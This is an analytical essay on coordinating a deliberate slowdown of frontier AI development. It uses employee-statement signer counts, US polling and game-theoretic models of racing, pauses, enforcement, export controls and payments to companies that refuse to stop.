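On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers that day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down now. The tools are for slowing AI "if it ever becomes necessary", according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

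According to the statement, competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, a reason that fits dilemma-type or assurance-type actors. Some signers went further. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that since nobody will stop unilaterally, "we must coordinate to slow down". Other signers were more hesitant. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. A third OpenAI employee signed despite opposing a stop, and promised accelerationist followers to fight any permanent pause.

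A signature is therefore good evidence that someone would accept a joint slowdown under some conditions, but much weaker evidence that they want one today. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% now but might be 10% in two years could prefer to race this year even if every rival held back, and still want a means of slowing down to be in place.

Mowshowitz also reproduces a comparison by Andrew Trask of the number of signers that evening with the number of staff that LinkedIn lists for three companies:

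| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

LinkedIn's figures are not official headcounts. The figure for Google DeepMind is probably too high, because some Google signers work elsewhere in the company. Meta had about 60 signers, and SpaceX's AI division was conspicuously missing.

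The other 96% may not have seen the statement, may have had no strong view, or may have worried about their careers, so their not signing does not show that they opposed it. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the first day's list of signers in *Pacing the Frontier*. Of the 1,134 signers, 267 had withheld their names, so many evidently thought that signing carried some risk. The risk may have seemed smaller at Anthropic, whose chief executive signed. Other people may have found the statement too weak, as the AI safety campaigner Nate Soares did. Some people signed later. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signers on 2 August, so at least 190 people missing from the first day's list had no lasting objection.

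Suppose 10% of the staff who would accept a joint slowdown signed, but only 2% of Deadlock-type staff did, and an observer initially assumes the two groups are equally large. Learning that someone signed lowers the chance that they are Deadlock-type from 50% to 17%, while learning that they didn't sign raises it only to 52%.

### The American public

The public is much less keen on speed than the researchers were. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February and asked whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. The answers were:

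- too quickly: 63%
- at about the right pace: 19%
- too slowly: 2%
- not sure: 16%

A later poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found a similar majority, with 64% saying AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Almost everyone in that poll gave an opinion, which may partly explain why more people chose "about right" and "too slow" than in February. In May, 71% said "too fast" in an Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

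Many Americans who think AI is advancing too quickly also doubt that the government can regulate it. In the February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to use it responsibly. Since 63% think AI is advancing too quickly, at least 30% must share that concern and also doubt the government's ability to regulate AI (63 + 67 − 100). Some of them might reject a government-run slowdown, for the same reasons that others distrust an enforcer. Most probably would not, since large majorities still want the government to act. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that about eight in ten want it to make keeping AI under human control a priority.

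All these respondents are American. Chinese opinion could be quite different, and a slowdown by everyone would have to include China.

### Polls that bring in rivals

In a Gallup poll, 9% wanted the government to prioritise developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules for safety and data security, while 80% preferred to keep the rules and 11% were unsure. Yet 79% also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% must therefore have wanted both the rules and the lead, as a dilemma-type actor would.

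Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that about eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to developing AI, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Because the second option tied speed to competition, voters who chose it might support slowing down if China did. Voters who wanted rapid development for another reason, such as medical progress, had no option that stated it.

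Questions about restraint by one side can be more revealing. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) describes an April survey in which most voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. People who would hold back while a rival raced prefer S (holding back alone) to P (both sides racing). Racing is not their dominant choice, so they cannot be Deadlock-type about those rules, whatever they think of a treaty. The survey is weaker evidence of such preferences than it looks, because losing the lead was only a possibility and stricter rules need not slow development much.

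Two proposals with majority support came closer to describing restraint by everyone. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They also report that about 60% supported the 2023 call for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. Neither proposal was limited to American developers, but neither specified that China would comply, and respondents who assumed it would not may have opposed the proposals for that reason.

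In May 2026, Fox News asked voters more directly about international coordination, though about AI rules rather than pace. It found that 51% wanted the United States to coordinate its rules with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently (Fox News, 2026). Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and six in ten Republicans chose independence. Acting independently could mean adopting stricter rules at home before other countries do, so the 49% is not an estimate of how many people would refuse a joint slowdown.

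As with Amodei, the answer may also depend on how much restraint is proposed. Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). More of them would presumably be Deadlock-type if the proposal were a halt than if it were a slowdown.

None of these questions is about what people think rivals want, which a test for Plous's perceptual dilemma would have to measure. The closest ones are about what rivals do or can do. In the Gallup poll, 85% agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was already under way, which would be true whether the other competitors were eager or afraid. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether the United States or China was more advanced in AI, and many were not sure. It would be useful to ask Americans and Chinese people to guess whether the other country's public would accept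 a slowdown by both countries.

### How many could be Deadlock-type?

The surveys are only precise enough to give wide ranges. The figures below are about a slower pace that everyone keeps to, and they don't count any harm an enforcer might cause.

| Group | Low | High | Assumption behind the low figure | Assumption behind the high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 16% | 65% | Only those who wanted "much faster" progress in 2023 would refuse | Everyone who wanted the current speed or more would refuse |
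| Company staff | 0% | 96% | Everyone who did not sign would accept | Everyone who did not sign would refuse |
| American public | 2% | 37% | Only those who say "too slowly" would refuse | Those who say "about right" or "not sure" would refuse too |

The low figure for researchers allows for the faster progress since 2023, which may have taken AI past the speed the "somewhat faster" group wanted. Both figures for researchers assume that people who did not answer the survey resemble those who did. The range would be 38% to 65% if researchers felt the same about today's pace as they did about the pace in 2023.

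The range for staff is wide because the July statement gives little information about people who did not sign it. The range also applies to a future slowdown, at a time when one proves necessary, because some signers might refuse one today. If staff resembled the researchers of 2023, between 16% and 65% would be Deadlock-type. But people who want AI built quickly may be more likely to join an AI company, and so may people who are worried about AI and want to influence how it develops.

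The public's range assumes that everyone who says "too quickly" would accept a slowdown by all. The low figure also counts the 2% who want more speed as Deadlock-type, although some of them may want it only because they fear China. Gallup's 9% and Fox's two in ten both fall within the range, and a reasonable guess seems to be that about one American in ten is Deadlock-type. Even at the high figure, a clear majority would accept a joint slowdown.

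### Headcount and power

A few executives, directors, investors and officials decide how fast AI develops, so the share of people who hold Deadlock preferences can be very different from the share of power those people hold. One way to describe the share of power is to give each person a weight wᵢ for their influence over the pace, with the weights adding up to 1. If dᵢ is 1 for a person with Deadlock preferences and 0 for anyone else, the share of power is Σ wᵢdᵢ.

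Suppose 30% of a company's staff are Deadlock-type, but ten people at the top share 90% of the influence equally. If one of the ten is Deadlock-type, Deadlock-type staff hold 12% of the influence (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3). If eight of the ten are, they hold 75%. Even a perfect survey of the staff would find the same 30% in both cases.

The July statement has more weight than the 4% figure suggests, because many of its signers are senior. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, its chief research officer and Amodei, and Mowshowitz notes that far more than 4% of the biggest names signed. But Mark Zuckerberg rejected an industry-wide slowdown in September, even though Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed in July. They don't necessarily disagree, since someone can want the tools and see no need to use them yet. When a chief scientist and a chief executive do disagree, the chief executive's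 view normally prevails.

Staff can gain influence by acting together. A company can replace a few researchers who leave in protest, but would struggle to replace its chief scientist and several hundred colleagues at once. Staff may lose this leverage if companies automate AI research and need fewer researchers. The signers wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating it.

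Voters have influence only through the officials they elect, and in October 2026 they could not easily use that influence on AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of Americans disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but few thought that either major party was better at dealing with it. A voter who wanted a slower pace had no obvious party to choose. Voters also care about other issues, so a politician can ignore a majority of 64% if few of those people would change their vote over AI. A small group of companies that spends heavily on elections may have more influence.

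## How many determined racers does it take to undo restraint by the rest?

A few Deadlock-type developers can stop a much larger group from pausing or slowing AI development, because the others cannot be sure who the racers are. The harm a determined racer does also depends on how close it is to the frontier, since developers with a long lead over it can ignore it for a while.

### When 8% is too many

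The assurance-type developer in the stag hunt example holds back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will. Suppose it has five rivals and must be that sure of all of them together. If each is independently a determined racer with probability d, and everyone else holds back, the chance that all five hold back is (1 − d)⁵. The developer therefore needs

(1 − d)⁵ ≥ 2/3, or d ≤ 1 − (2/3)^(1/5) ≈ 7.8%.

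Above 7.8%, it races. At that limit, a group of six developers would contain no determined racer at all in about six cases out of ten, so restraint can fail in a group where probably nobody wants a race. The limit falls as the number of rivals grows:

| Rivals to trust | Highest share of determined racers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 5 | 7.8% |
| 10 | 4.0% |
| 20 | 2.0% |

Perhaps one in ten Americans is Deadlock-type. If the heads of AI companies resembled the American public, the chance that all five rivals would hold back would be 59%, which is too low. Dilemma-type developers also count towards d unless there is a binding agreement, which leaves only the Deadlock types.

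The limit is this strict because it assumes that a single racer is enough to undo the others' restraint and that the rivals' preferences are independent. If the developer could tolerate one racer among its five rivals, d could rise to about 23%. The preferences may also be correlated, since executives who read the same evidence and answer to the same investors may well all want to race or all be willing to stop. If all five rivals were always of the same type, trusting them would be no harder than trusting one, and the limit would return to 33%.

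### How fear spreads from type to type

The calculation also assumes that every developer who isn't a determined racer holds back, which may be too hopeful. *Arms Races and Negotiations*, a 2004 paper by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, models two countries that each decide whether to acquire new weapons without knowing exactly how much the other wants them. Each country is almost certainly assurance-type, with a very small chance that it always prefers to arm. Under some conditions, the only equilibrium is still one in which both countries arm for certain.

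In a hypothetical example of the mechanism, two AI developers each belong to one of five groups. Each knows its own group but not its rival's.

| Share of developers | Chance of restraint needed to hold back | Highest chance it can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Never holds back | – |
| 10% | 96% | 95% |
| 20% | 88% | 85% |
| 30% | 70% | 65% |
| 35% | 40% | 35% |

The first group, 5% of developers, always races. Most developers will never meet one of its members, but nobody can be more than 95% sure that a rival will hold back. The second group needs slightly more certainty than that, so it races too. Now 15% of developers race, so the third group, which needs 88%, can be at most 85% sure and also races. The fourth group and then the fifth race for the same reason, so everyone races, even developers who would have held back given little better than a one-in-three chance that a rival would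 too.

The chain is easy to break at the start, because a small change in how many determined racers people believe there are can have a very large effect. If determined racers made up 3% instead of 5%, the second group could be 97% sure that a rival wasn't one and would hold back, and so could everyone after it.

### Why talking can help even if racers lie

Baliga and Sjöström also found that letting players communicate before they choose whether to arm can stop arming from spreading. If the share of players who always arm is small enough, their game with messages has an equilibrium in which an arms race almost never happens, even though the messages aren't binding and don't directly affect payoffs.

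In the example, suppose each developer first says whether it is calm or worried. The nervous 10% admit that they are worried, and everyone else claims to be calm, including the determined racers, who want their rivals to hold back. Three things can then happen:

- If both say they are calm, the chance that the other is a determined racer is 5/90, or 5.6%. All the remaining groups can accept that, so they hold back.
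- If only one says it is worried, both race.
- If both say they are worried, each knows that the other is not a determined racer, because those claim to be calm. Both hold back.

The two developers now both hold back 73% of the time, whereas before they never both did. The nervous group had spread its fear to everyone else, and the conversation separates that group from the rest.

The nervous developers must also prefer to tell the truth. Suppose one of them values joint restraint at 10, racing alone at 0.5, a joint race at 0 and holding back alone at −228. Admitting that it is nervous gives it a 10% chance of joint restraint with another nervous developer, for an expected value of 1. Claiming to be calm and then racing lets it race alone in 85% of cases, for an expected value of about 0.4, so it does better by being honest. But if racing alone were worth 2, lying would have an expected value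 of 1.7, and the arrangement would fail because nervous developers would lie. Talk therefore seems more promising between governments that arm mainly out of fear than between companies, which can earn a great deal by being alone in front.

Talk of this kind never reveals which developers are determined racers. Better information about this wouldn't help the racers, for the reasons given earlier, but it would help the others a great deal. Suppose there are six developers, each with a 10% chance of being a determined racer. Without more information, the assurance types all race and get a payoff of 2 each. With a reliable public list of racers, an assurance type holds back whenever the other five are all willing to do the same, which happens 59% of the time, and then gets 4. The list therefore raises its expected payoff from 2 to about 3.2. A Deadlock-type developer might even pay to keep its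 own name off the list.

### How long a lead lasts

Even when developers know that one rival will never stop, they need not race if it is far enough behind. Suppose a group of developers is nine months ahead of a rival that refuses to stop, and this refuser moves at the group's old speed. The group can stop completely for nine months before the refuser catches up. More generally, if the group leads by L months of progress at its old speed, and the refuser now moves at v times that speed and the group at u times, the refuser catches up after L/(v − u) months.

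| Refuser's speed | Group stops | Group goes at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 months | Never caught |
| 75% | 12 months | 36 months |
| 100% | 9 months | 18 months |
| 150% | 6 months | 9 months |

A developer that refuses to pause might speed up by hiring researchers or buying chips that the others no longer need, or slow down if it had been learning from the leaders' new models. The others can pause without losing their lead only until the closest refuser catches up, so a long lead over China helps little if a company in California is two months behind and won't join.

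Current leads are short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) argues that the United States can therefore slow down for about a month without an international agreement, as long as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google coordinate. A reply on the same page supports the estimated gap with China, noting that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162 on an index that combines many benchmarks, a score an American model had first passed six months earlier, on 23 April. The comparison covers only released models, so the gap between companies' internal models could be longer or shorter.

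Companies with such leads can take small steps to slow down without falling behind. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extreme capabilities. Anthropic's new waiting period of 14 days per generation would then add 84 days. A company nine months ahead could accept that delay whatever its rivals did, but a company only a few weeks ahead could not.

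A developer that uses up its lead now also won't have it later, when the danger may be greater. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) describes Anthropic's apparent plan as racing to the most capable AI it can control and then using up its lead on safety research, but expects that lead to be less than a month.

### When slowing pays against a rival that never slows

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh examine what a profit-seeking leader should do about a rival that always races. A leader that keeps level with safety gives up some of its lead in exchange for a period without risk while its rival catches up.

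Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on λ, the overall risk of a race. If λ is greater than (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress and α is a firm's gain from its own progress, the leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never will. With the earlier figures (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3), this cutoff is 1. At a risk of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a leader with a small head start would earn 0.3396 by slowing until its rival caught up and then racing, and 0.3448 by racing at once. The leader therefore races, although it earns only about 1.5% more by doing so. At the same risk, two firms that could trust each other would both prefer pacing.

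The leader's starting point also matters. In this model, capabilities that are ahead of safety remain dangerous during a pause. A leader whose capabilities are too far ahead of safety would face a long, risky wait if it paused, so it prefers to keep racing. This is a reason to slow down before the gap between capabilities and safety becomes large.

Pacing between two willing firms also depends on how long new capabilities stay hidden before release. Between the two cutoffs for risk, the longest delay that pacing can survive rises with the danger. With the same figures and a constant risk whenever the leader is ahead of safety, it is:

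| Risk (λ) | Longest delay, in the model's periods |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

If a period were a year, the three middle figures would be about one, three and seven months. That would mean the firms discount the future implausibly fast, so the pattern is more useful than the exact numbers. Firms need prompt disclosure to hold back if they think the danger is moderate, but not if they think it is very high.

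### Not knowing whether a rival will ever stop

*Racing to Ruin* adds uncertainty about whether a rival is determined to race. In its model, each firm thinks the other may never stop, stopping is permanent, and a firm learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay.

Take the earlier figures for this model, in which a year of a firm's own progress raises its profits by 10% and a year of its rival's lowers them by 6%. Set the yearly risk of disaster at 12% and the discount rate at 5%. In multiples of current yearly profits, a firm's prospects are worth:

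- 20 if both firms stop now
- 7.7 if both race for ever
- 4.3 if it stops and its rival never does

Suppose a willing rival would see the firm stop and immediately do the same. The firm then does better to stop first than to race forever if it thinks the chance that its rival is willing is above about 21%. That is far below the two-thirds needed when neither can see the other's choice, because stopping visibly can lead the rival to stop too.

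Slow detection reduces the benefit. Fudenberg and Koh show that if firms take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race for ever, which makes disaster certain. But with the figures above, the average delay would have to exceed 16 years, so ordinary secrecy would not be enough on its own to keep two firms racing if both were willing to stop.

Distrust is more damaging. Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges of trust when the danger is already high enough for both firms to prefer a joint stop:

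- With low trust, every equilibrium leads to disaster.
- With intermediate trust, the firms may stop at once or may race for ever.
- With high trust, the chance that two willing firms race for ever is small, and it shrinks quickly as trust rises.

Better monitoring does not always help in the intermediate range. When firms can see each other stop fairly quickly, each is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. That can eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop immediately. If detection becomes faster still, the equilibrium returns. A policy that makes AI companies somewhat more open could therefore make a voluntary stop less likely for a time, unless something else determines who stops first.

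### Alexander, Irving and the question of who goes first

AI safety campaigners argued about this question in the autumn of 2026. In his essay *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander coined the term SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") for the view that careful companies and countries must stop even if others keep racing, and that careful employees should resign. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises Alexander's case against it. Alexander argues that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of surviving lies in worlds without one, where it matters that careful companies are ahead and employ careful people.

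In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause that the companies most concerned about safety work out among themselves. If both fail, he wants those companies to build the most dangerous systems with as large a lead as possible and use that lead for safety work.

That last resort drew the strongest criticism. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), by a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues that in practice it is the same as openly trying to dominate the race, since both mean that good people should accelerate so that bad people do not get there first. Any developer that thinks itself more careful than its rivals could follow the same advice. Outsiders could not tell a frightened company that did so from a Deadlock type, and in Baliga and Sjöström's model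 that is how fear spreads. The advice may still be right for a company whose rivals are determined to race, but if they are not, following it helps to create the race the company feared.

Irving (2026) says in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander's arguments fail against a better kind of pause, in which one leading company would stop its largest training runs and perhaps its smaller capability research too. It would move staff to safety and products instead of dismissing them, and resume training if others did not join. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with every rival.

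A company needs less confidence that its rivals will follow if it can resume racing after a pause. Suppose it values two years of joint restraint at 4, two years of joint racing at 2 and two years of holding back alone at 0. It should stop for good only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the others will follow. If it tries a three-month pause first and nobody follows, its payoff falls only from 2 to 1.75, so an 11% chance is enough. If the lost ground also lowered the value of racing afterwards from 2 to 1.5, the company would need a 26% chance. If five rivals all had to follow, it could tolerate a determined-racer share of about 36% without that loss and 24% with it, compared with 7.8% when everyone chooses blindly.

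Even a three-month pause is a serious sacrifice for a company whose lead is only a few months. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, Decker (2026) objects that trailing companies would catch up during a pause and that developers would then take more risks, because a lead is what allows them to be cautious. This is a strong argument against an open-ended pause but a weaker one against a short pause with a fixed end date.

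It is hard to judge how likely others are to follow. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said "I think so", and Amodei agreed that he would prefer it. Amodei has since called a pause undesirable, so old answers may be a poor guide to whether others would follow.

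Irving also points out that conditional agreements require companies to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' behavior. His own plan has some of the same weakness, because before the company resumes, it must decide whether the others have joined. A rival that announced a pause but secretly kept training could keep it waiting. Publishing the end date and the conditions for an extension in advance would limit the loss.

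The table compares the proposals when one developer is determined to race and everyone else is willing to stop.

| Proposal | Racer level with the leaders | Racer nine months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for good, alone or together | Racer takes the lead at once | Racer takes the lead after nine months |
| Pause agreed among willing companies | Almost no time gained | Up to nine months gained |
| One company's conditional pause | Ends, at the price of the trial | Can grow into a joint pause of up to nine months |
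| Worldwide pause backed by governments | Lasts if a government can bind the racer | Lasts if a government can bind the racer |

A company that tries Irving's pause loses little even if a rival would race regardless. Only the worldwide pause could last longer than the lead, and only if somebody can force that rival to stop. Mowshowitz thinks the two camps are closer in practice than they appear, and that reasonable calls for companies to stop may help both a global pause and the fallback.

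### Binding a company that refuses

A law can restrain a Deadlock-type company without its consent. With the standard payoffs, such a company gains 2 by racing whether its rivals race or not. A fine deters it only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught is more than 2, so a company with an even chance of escaping must face a fine above 4. It may be hard to set a fine high enough to deter a very rich company. Amodei proposes letting the government block dangerous training runs or releases instead, which makes it harder for the company to treat the penalty as a business expense.

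People who distrust the enforcer object to giving it the power to block. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent secretive or arbitrary decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is immature, but still prefers such judgements to letting companies weigh the dangers of their own work. An actor that refuses to hold back will also try to stop the law from passing, and is more likely to succeed if it is rich or if the government shares its preferences. Even if the law passes, a domestic law does not bind a determined racer abroad.

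Amodei's "Race to the Top" does not require a law. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This gives rivals a recruiting reason to take precautions, so it could work even on a Deadlock-type company. It is unlikely to persuade such a company to give up its place at the frontier, because being at the frontier also attracts recruits.

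### Limiting what the racer can use

Governments can also slow a refuser by restricting its access to chips. In the example of the nine-month lead, halving the refuser's speed doubles how long the others can stop, from nine months to eighteen. This is one of the few measures that work on a Deadlock-type state, because neither the company nor its government has to agree to it.

But export controls can make a willing rival less willing to slow down, and they give it a reason to build its own chip industry. The right policy depends on the rival's type, but policymakers have to choose before anyone is sure what that is. Amodei would keep the controls while the United States seeks coordination with China. Lifland would try to slow China down if his proposed pause and talks failed. Keeping the controls is safer if China is Deadlock-type, because nobody can recall chips once they are sold. If China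 is dilemma-type, offering to relax the controls in return for inspections might be worth more than the extra months gained by keeping them.

For domestic regulation, Lifland favours capping the computing power that companies use for AI research over blocking models that reach a capability threshold. A cap requires fewer judgements about how dangerous a model is, and inspectors can apply the same limit to a company that denies there is any danger. But a cap can become outdated as researchers learn to do more with the same chips.

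Fudenberg and Koh mention work on sustaining cooperation between the United States and China by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. Such a threat lowers the value of racing, so it could in principle deter even a Deadlock-type government. It could also start a war, and a government that doubted the threat would keep racing.

### Paying the racer to stop

The gentlest way to get a refuser to hold back is to pay it, and the price depends on what the other developers would do without a deal. Suppose the payoffs are in money and a single refuser has the standard Deadlock preferences. If the others would race without a deal, joint restraint lowers the refuser's payoff from 2 to 1, so it needs slightly more than 1. If they would hold back anyway, its payoff falls from 3 to 1, so it needs slightly more than 2. The willing developers can therefore pay less by making their own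 restraint conditional on the refuser's. Five assurance-type developers that each gain 2 from joint restraint could easily afford either price.

The five companies would have trouble agreeing on who should pay. Each would rather receive the money, so each has a reason to pretend that it would refuse to hold back. Competitors that pay one another to produce less also risk breaking antitrust law, although a government could make the payment instead.

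Offering money for restraint works best with a company that races for profit. Someone who believes delay will cause deaths would probably want the benefits of AI instead, such as guaranteed funding for medical AI during the pause. A government that wants to lead the world in AI might ask for more than any group of companies could offer, and a successionist might refuse any offer.
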